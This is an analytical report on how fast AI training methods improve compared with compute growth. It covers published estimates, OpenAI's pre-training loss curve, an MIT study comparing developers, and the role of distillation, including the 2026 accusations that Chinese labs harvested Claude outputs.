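If the old method needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach performance level Q and the new one needs 2 × 10^24, the gain is 4, so a developer using the old method would need four times as much compute to match the new one. Algorithmic progress is the rate at which such gains build up. Yearly gains multiply, so a gain of 4 over two years averages a factor of 2 a year.

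Researchers usually have to estimate C_old, because nobody wants to train a very large model with outdated methods. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* An AI company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It knows how its 2025 methods improve with scale, so it can calculate that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP (C_old) to match the 2026 model. The compute-equivalent gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3.

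The 2026 model is therefore as good as the old methods would have made it with ten times the 2025 compute. A factor of 3 comes from extra compute and a factor of 3.3 from better methods. Logarithms turn these factors into shares that add up to 100%:

share from methods = log(3.3) / (log(3.3) + log(3)) ≈ 52%

If a method's gain changes with scale, the share of progress credited to methods depends on whether methods or compute is counted first. In Davidson's example, the 2026 methods give only a 2.5-fold gain at the 2025 level of compute, which would lower their share to 40%.

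Most published estimates measure how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, not what share of progress at the frontier comes from methods. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is reachable, can read published methods and can distil from a stronger model. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known level but doesn't let a developer with the same compute go beyond it. The rate of catching up may therefore overstate what methods add at the frontier. That rate is more useful to a smaller developer that wants to match last year's best model, while the methods' share of frontier progress is more relevant to whether anyone could have built that model without a large lab's compute.

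### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper to train

The usual reference for past progress is a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023. They related each model's size, training data and date to how well it predicted text. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for this factor is 1.5 to 64.

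Tests of question-answering or coding are closer to what users care about, but models soon score near 100% on any one test, which makes long trends hard to follow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, and chose the values that best fitted this equation:

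expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because the tests overlap, the equation places models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on that scale, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The team then used estimates of training compute to work out how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Their main method estimated a fall of about 6-fold a year, with confidence intervals from 2 to 50 across model families. Two other methods gave 10-fold and 20-fold, according to Epoch AI.

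*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, gives a still higher estimate. It combines estimates of the training compute of models from 2023 to 2025 with Artificial Analysis' index of their test scores. For each of a dozen capability levels, Scher picked the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to them to estimate how quickly the compute needed fell each year. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgment was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60 in the title.

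| Estimate | Stage of training | Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed two years after a first model used 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training only | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | Includes later training | 16 times | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Includes later training | 57 times | 3.1 × 10^21 |

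Compounded over two years, the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of about 360. A developer with a tenth of a large lab's compute could match the lab's model in about two years at the lowest rate, or in under seven months at the highest.

The figure of 57 depends heavily on one capability level, where the fitted line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year. That line is based on six models released within seven months, so extending it to a full year greatly magnifies small differences between them. Without that level, the weighted average drops to about 25. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example of the same problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

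### The objection about inefficient models

In an online discussion of Scher's analysis, a critic argued that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. Many people believe their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient training. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some level of capability, the next developer to reach it seems to have made a breakthrough, even if it used ordinary methods.

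Scher repeated the calculation without the two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main cause, but the drop still shows how sensitive the average is to removing just two models.

A related weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the analysis leaves out closed models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate with much confidence. Scher noted that OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute. Including it would have made the line start lower and so fall more slowly. The critic also suspected that developers had increasingly trained their models for the tests, and pointed out that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference. Even so, the critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catching up. Scher forecast 20 times for the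 following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap arises because the 2024 study covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models were about ten times more efficient on tests of science and mathematics. Spread over the two and a half years of Scher's data, a tenfold gain would multiply the yearly improvement by 2.5, raising it from threefold to 7.5-fold.

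The estimates also depend on which models are included. Scher followed only the models that set records for low compute, and some of these may be distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger model. Published training totals normally leave out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training gives a gain of more than 30-fold, but a developer without BERT would have had to train both models, using 103% of BERT's compute. Some of the studies try to exclude distilled models and still find fast progress, so distillation can't explain all of it.

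The statistical studies have a different problem. Anson Ho, who led both, wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that one of the models assumes every lab has equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Whitfill's own study with Snodin and Becker estimated growth of 3 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

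Comparing two models from the same lab avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier but does much better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Based on how OpenAI's other models improved with compute, Ho estimates an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year, though this comes from only one pair of models and one exam. Ho's overall guess, which includes all stages of training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

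These rates give a rough estimate of how much progress at the frontier comes from better methods. If the compute used for the best models grows fourfold a year, an algorithmic gain of 3 times a year would account for 44% of the combined growth, 6 times for 56%, and 10 times for 62%. Methods would therefore have contributed roughly half on any of these central estimates. The uncertainty is much wider, from 23% at 1.5 times a year to 74% at 50 times. Rates measured on developers who are catching up probably also overstate the gain at the frontier.

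### Better data or better models

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a tenfold gain each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. DeepSeek-V3 handles attention differently and is a mixture of experts, but these changes don't look large enough to account for a factor of a million. Ho suggests that a few methods whose gains grow with scale explain part of the difference, and that better data explains much of the rest. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully and have other models write some of the text. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers.

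In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that separates the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of training text. The first collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The last, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and contains text that a trained filter selected as likely to improve a model. Patel and Han paired old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data, then trained each model from scratch with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP.

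The researchers compared the models by their combined score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They couldn't use how well each model predicted text, because each data collection contained different text. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better model recipes, or a factor of 1.51 per year for data and 1.24 for models.

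Patel and Han measured the combined change directly and found a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. That is little more than the gain from data alone, and well below the 44 times that multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give. They also report that the effects on test scores are mostly additive, with simple addition explaining 88% of the differences between combinations. But additive scores don't imply that compute gains multiply, because the compute needed for one more point depends on where a model starts. The 12.0 and 3.7 are best read as separate measurements.

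The largest models of 2025 probably used over ten million times as much compute as the largest in this experiment, and Patel and Han give several reasons why the balance may be different at that scale:

- Many advances in model design were meant to make large training runs possible at all. Big runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and small runs seldom have these problems, so a method that prevents them gains nothing in the experiment.
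- A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text. A large one may do better with more text of lower average quality.
- Strict filtering leaves less text. A developer that needs trillions of tokens would have to repeat the filtered text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, rougher collection.

The first point may apply to mixture of experts and to the attention methods that make long contexts affordable. The experiment also does not measure the benefit of grouped-query attention, which lowers the cost of serving a model but not of training it.

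The results also depend on the tests. Models trained on The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the ten tests reward knowledge of ordinary English web text. A coding test might have reversed that order. The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning and text written by other models, where labs now put a lot of effort. It is good evidence that data mattered more than model design for small models, but weak evidence about frontier models. All of the data and recipes were public, so developers of any size could have had the same gains.

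### OpenAI's pre-training curve

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the large labs' progress from finished products. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal measurements of pre-training loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads "I really like" and gives a probability to each possible next token. The tester looks up the probability of the token that really came next, such as "chocolate", and repeats this for every token in a body of text. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

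loss = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n) / n

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically assign the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

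In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, with a break in February 2026 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take about six months. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's uncertainty range for the factor of 7.1 as 4 to 10.

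The curve shows that OpenAI's pre-training improved much faster in 2026, but it doesn't show why, because its horizontal axis is time rather than training compute, which Raschka would have liked to see. Better methods would explain all of the drop in loss if compute had stayed the same, but only part of it if OpenAI had also enlarged its training runs.

Better methods and more compute may both have contributed to the break around March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then solved the problem. That March, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described a new model as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of accumulated improvements at once and also began using compute that it previously couldn't. The sudden jump would then be a delayed gain, and the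 2026 rate of progress would be a poor guide to later years. gw treats this as the leading explanation, not as established fact.

The measurement may also distort the trend. OpenAI used a fairly small set of text from its own codebase, so adding more code to the training data could lower the loss without making the model better at other tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise even if the model understands the text equally well. That change came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a break in 2026, but it could hide some of the earlier progress and make the later fall look steeper.

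### Progress that the loss doesn't measure

Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The later model was far more capable, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from the stages after pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) confirms that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Pachocki with data on Anthropic's own models.

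Models with similar losses can differ substantially in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on a combined index of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to Radar Digital. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

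These results show that capability doesn't depend only on the scale of pre-training. The gains may still have required extra compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute and a reasoning model uses more each time it answers. A developer that moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning can raise its scores with a better method, with more total compute or with both. The index scores are also only roughly comparable, since Anthropic's testers didn't use the same settings for every model.

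The same gap appears in 2026, but in the other direction. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's loss began falling faster but measures of capability didn't speed up as much, and that researchers disagree about why. Loss falling seven times faster therefore doesn't mean that capabilities improved seven times faster.

### What Anthropic and Google credit

Kaplan claims that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, which is the strongest claim for methods by anyone at a large lab. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point on social media, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). He wrote that much of the recent jump in ability came from better algorithms,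 and that models could reach a higher level with the same compute or less.

The compute figure is valuable because Anthropic knows it directly, while outsiders have to guess. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so some of Anthropic's 2026 models moved the frontier forward with less compute than the biggest runs of the year before, an advance that more compute can't explain. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. A study that relied on such estimates for recent models would have underestimated the contribution of better methods.

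But a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP doesn't show how much compute grew from one Claude model to the next, and Kaplan gave no compute-equivalent gain that others could check. "Most" also allows for a few models above the ceiling. Anthropic has some interest in this conclusion, since Kaplan was arguing about how to set limits on AI development, and rapid algorithmic progress weakens the case for limits based on compute.

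The figure also covers only training, not the research that made the training efficient. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, and would cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. The $4.1 billion that Anthropic is estimated to have spent on compute for research and training in 2025 would pay for about 30 such runs. Even if Anthropic trained several models at that scale, most of the money would have gone to other work, such as experiments and unreleased models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab can therefore need a very large number of chips to find better methods, even if those methods account for most of its progress.

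In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the long-run trend on the company's internal index of capabilities. Google credited this to more compute and greater organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This is evidence that a large lab still gets results by adding compute, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from compute, because "organisational investment" could include hiring researchers who improve the methods.

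Google's explanation is compatible with Kaplan's, because Kaplan was describing several years of growth at Anthropic, while Google was explaining why one model did better than the company's usual trend. Steady improvements in methods could produce most of that trend, while an unusually large amount of compute lifts a single model above it. Outsiders would need the kind of data Davidson wants AI companies to publish to measure the two contributions, including how well one year's methods perform with the previous year's compute.

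## Which developers get the most from their training compute

Estimates of algorithmic progress describe the field as a whole, so they can't show whether DeepSeek gets more from its training compute than OpenAI does. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared developers directly, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in test scores came from compute, how much from methods the whole field shared, and how much from things a particular developer did better than others, the "secret sauce" of the title.

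### How the 809-model study works

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, with an adjustment for lucky guesses. Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute with a standard approximation, C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. They then fitted this equation, in which y is the score as a fraction:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

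The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect is how much better a company's models score than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The model effect is whatever remains. An effect of size E changes the log-odds as much as multiplying compute by 10^(E / 0.789), so each effect can be converted to a compute-equivalent gain.

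By this measure, shared methods improved 7.5-fold between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). Tenfold more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so a 7.5-fold gain adds

0.789 × log10(7.5) = 0.789 × 0.875 ≈ 0.69

That doubles the odds of a correct answer, since e^0.69 ≈ 2. A model that scored 50% would score 67%, and one that scored 90% would score 95%. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5 times a year, close to the older estimate of 3 times a year for pre-training.

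### Compute at the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute. The share was 77% for the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also followed the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15%. The compute needed for that fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The changes in log-odds were:

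| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. In the second comparison, shared and private methods contributed about equally and together made up for the reduction in compute.

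Compute explains much less of the variation among ordinary models. Across all 809 models, it accounts for 32% of the differences in scores, and 47% is not explained by compute, period or developer. Among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

### What the study finds about each developer

Dividing each published developer effect by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result gives these factors, relative to small developers:

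| Developer | Compute factor | Statistically distinguishable from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |

All ten beat the baseline, but several of the estimates are very imprecise. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8 for DeepSeek and 0.2 to more than 500 for OpenAI, so the study can't rank those two.

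The ranking gives little support to the idea that having less compute makes a developer more efficient. Two rich American chip and software companies lead it, and DeepSeek comes last. Mertens and colleagues also tested whether developers of smaller models use compute better. Developers whose models were ten times larger had factors 6.6 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

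The study's "small developers" also differ from the smaller developers that people hold up as examples to large labs. The study counts DeepSeek and the Chinese start-up 01.AI as major developers, and gives Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu no factor of their own. The baseline group includes many non-profit organisations, and much of the data consists of modified versions of other people's models. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the scores, 770 entries derive from 211 base models. Outperforming this group is therefore an easy test for a company that trains its own models from scratch.

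### Why the numbers need care

DeepSeek's low factor may be due in large part to how the study counts compute. Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. The gap probably arises because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's technical report gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion used per token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The standard estimate of training compute, 6ND (6 × parameters × tokens), gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP with all the parameters, which matches the study's figure, and 3.3 × 10^24 with only those used per token. The study therefore seems to have counted 18 times as much arithmetic as DeepSeek performed on this model. Correcting the count would raise the estimated contribution of V3's methods by about one point of log-odds.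 DeepSeek's overall factor would rise too, by an amount that depends on how many of its other models in the data have the same design.

The same problem weakens a check on the 80–90% figure. Closed labs rarely publish the size of their models, so the study uses estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for the sizes of 16 models. When Mertens and colleagues left those models out, DeepSeek-V3 was the best remaining model, and compute still contributed 1.5 of the 1.8 points of log-odds that separate it from Llama 2 70B. But with V3's compute corrected and everything else unchanged, compute contributes only about 0.5 points.

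The estimate of GPT-4.5's compute may be too high as well. The study puts it at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but the largest training runs had probably only just passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Kaplan has said that public estimates for Anthropic's models usually run too high. If GPT-4.5 took 10^26 FLOP, compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or about two-thirds of the gain. Extra compute may also improve the largest models less than the single coefficient implies. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, tenfold more compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds.

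The choice of starting model matters even more. Llama 2 70B wasn't the best model when it came out in July 2023, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. Compute grows 5,000-fold in 19 months because the comparison starts with a weaker open model and ends with a very large closed one. At fourfold a year, the growth rate used earlier for the best models, it would have grown about ninefold. This largely explains why the study attributes 80–90% of the gain to compute when other estimates attribute about half. A 7.5-fold improvement in shared methods is 19% of the combined gain (in logarithms) if compute grew 5,000-fold, but 48% if it grew ninefold. The studies' estimates of how fast methods improved are roughly the same, and their results differ mainly because of how fast compute grew. Compute is probably still the largest single reason why frontier models score higher than others,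 but the 80–90% figure is too high to use as a general rule.

Other weaknesses affect the comparison between developers:

- MMLU-Pro is a single exam, and a developer that trains on material resembling it will look more efficient than it is. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread within developers rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, which they suggest may mean that some developers had targeted mathematics.
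- The period effects are nearly identical for the second and third periods. Taken literally, shared methods improved almost eightfold and then stopped improving in 2024, which is hard to square with every other estimate of progress.
- The data stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, so they contain neither R1 nor any of the later models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu that made people ask whether large labs should copy them.

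As with DistilBERT, the study's compute figures leave out the training of any larger model that a small one learned from. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 8 trillion tokens, and then distilling from the original. By the same formula, the larger model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as Minitron and six times as much as Flan-UL2. Minitron is the study's example of a 50-fold saving, but a developer without a larger model to start from would have saved no compute by following Nvidia's route. Microsoft, which has almost the same factor as Nvidia, is known for its small Phi models, which were trained largely on text generated by larger models. The developers that look most efficient may be those with the best access to a strong model.

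### Three ways to make up for less compute

Epoch AI considers how a developer with a tenth of a large lab's compute could keep up. It could find better methods first, copy the large lab's methods, or train on the outputs of the large lab's models. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. If both learn to train with half the compute, the large lab still has ten times as much as the smaller developer.

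A shortage of chips gives a developer good reason to try risky designs such as DeepSeek's latent attention. A large lab may prefer a proven recipe because a failed run costs it many times more. But experiments also take compute, and some improvements are worth more at larger scale. Large labs can also outbid their rivals for researchers. Epoch AI puts early-career research pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. If anything, Epoch AI expects the large labs to find new methods faster.

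Developers can copy a rival's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, knowing little more than the outline of the design. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Several labs likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a lab that understands a rival's method still has to train a new model with it, which might take three months, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. Epoch AI also cites research on ordinary companies in which a 10% rise in R&D by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. Market value is a different measure from training efficiency, but the result doesn't suggest that copying could replace 90% of a lab's compute.

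Epoch AI considers distillation, the third route, the most convincing explanation of how smaller developers keep up. It estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs can cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

### What distillation transfers

DeepSeek published a useful test when it released R1. It had R1 write about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and used them to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and doctorate-level science questions (GPQA):

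| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, even the smallest model scores 86% as high as R1, but on GPQA, where each question has four choices, its score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model can learn a well-practised skill from a modest amount of text, but it has limited capacity for the knowledge needed to answer a wide range of questions. The four billion tokens are also only the last part of the training, because Alibaba had already pre-trained every Qwen model in the table.

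Estimates based on a wider range of abilities are less dramatic. Olmo 3, the openly documented model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it could account for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's mini models appear to be several times smaller than the models they learned from, but they do almost as well in conversation. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall.

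### The accusations of 2026

Outsiders can see that smaller developers could benefit from distilling large labs' models, but not how much they do it. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which can observe the traffic to its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers and gave much larger totals:

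| Developer | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total | – |
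| SenseTime | – | No total | – |

The September column can't be used to rank the developers because the counting periods differ. Also, not every exchange represents a piece of training text. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's traffic over one ten-day period went to cleaning up data Zhipu had already collected.

The National Security Agency and other US agencies made further accusations, naming six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September. On 30 September, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

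The companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, described distillation as a widely used way to make models smaller and the accusation as an attempt to hold China back. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

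In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The most specific reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). He pointed out sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had followed on 15 July, which is too little time to train a frontier model. Anthropic's September findings are consistent with this objection, since the campaigns it attributes to Moonshot targeted its older Opus models. But Moonshot could have learned from Opus without ever using Fable, so the objection doesn't rule out distillation.

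### How much the borrowed outputs help

Anthropic wrote in February that its rivals' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In September it added that distillation had brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent work in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the distillation campaigns had collected, but it gave no figures for the gains. Anthropic also uses this dependence to defend US export controls on chips, arguing that progress that relies on American models isn't evidence that China can do without American hardware. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole.

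Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, makes the most detailed sceptical case. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February accusations, estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Lambert thought this could meaningfully improve a model's later training, where Olmo 3 had used a comparable set of 20 billion tokens. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were enough only for a small experiment. If the September count of 12.1 million exchanges is right, that judgment needs revising, because at the same length per exchange they come to between 120 and 300 billion tokens in two weeks.

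Lambert's doubts have more to do with how developers use the borrowed text than with its volume. In a later post as natolambert, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that a developer uses the text early in training to show its model what good reasoning in a new area looks like. The model then has to improve through reinforcement learning on its own attempts at tasks. Those attempts take most of the compute at this stage, and another company's model can't supply them. As reinforcement learning has grown, the share of the final result that comes from imitation has shrunk. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. Teams working on open models have had trouble replacing an older teacher with a more capable one, because students sometimes learn less from the new teacher.

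*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from frontier models gives a new reasoning model a fast start, but denies that this is the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to frontier models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

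None of these writers denies that distillation helps. An experiment could measure how much by training the same model with and without text generated by another model, then finding how much extra compute the version without it needs to match the other's performance. The developers that could run this experiment at full scale have not published one.

Generating training text takes a great deal of hardware. Olmo 3's team used millions of chip-hours, partly on a government supercomputer, to produce its own. A developer that can't buy enough chips can instead buy output from a rival, whose data center then does the computing. A measure of efficiency that counts only the developer's own compute leaves out the rival's share. Lambert thinks Chinese labs are probably slightly more efficient than Western ones, out of necessity, but calls the claim that they are substantially more efficient misleading.

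### Ideas and data that flow to larger developers

Large labs also borrow from smaller developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed reports and release their models' weights, so a large lab can read about a new attention design and test it within weeks. Smaller developers trying to learn from OpenAI or Anthropic have to work from hints and outputs. Epoch AI notes that researchers also move in both directions, including from universities to large labs. A published method probably gives its inventor only a short lead over richer rivals as a result.

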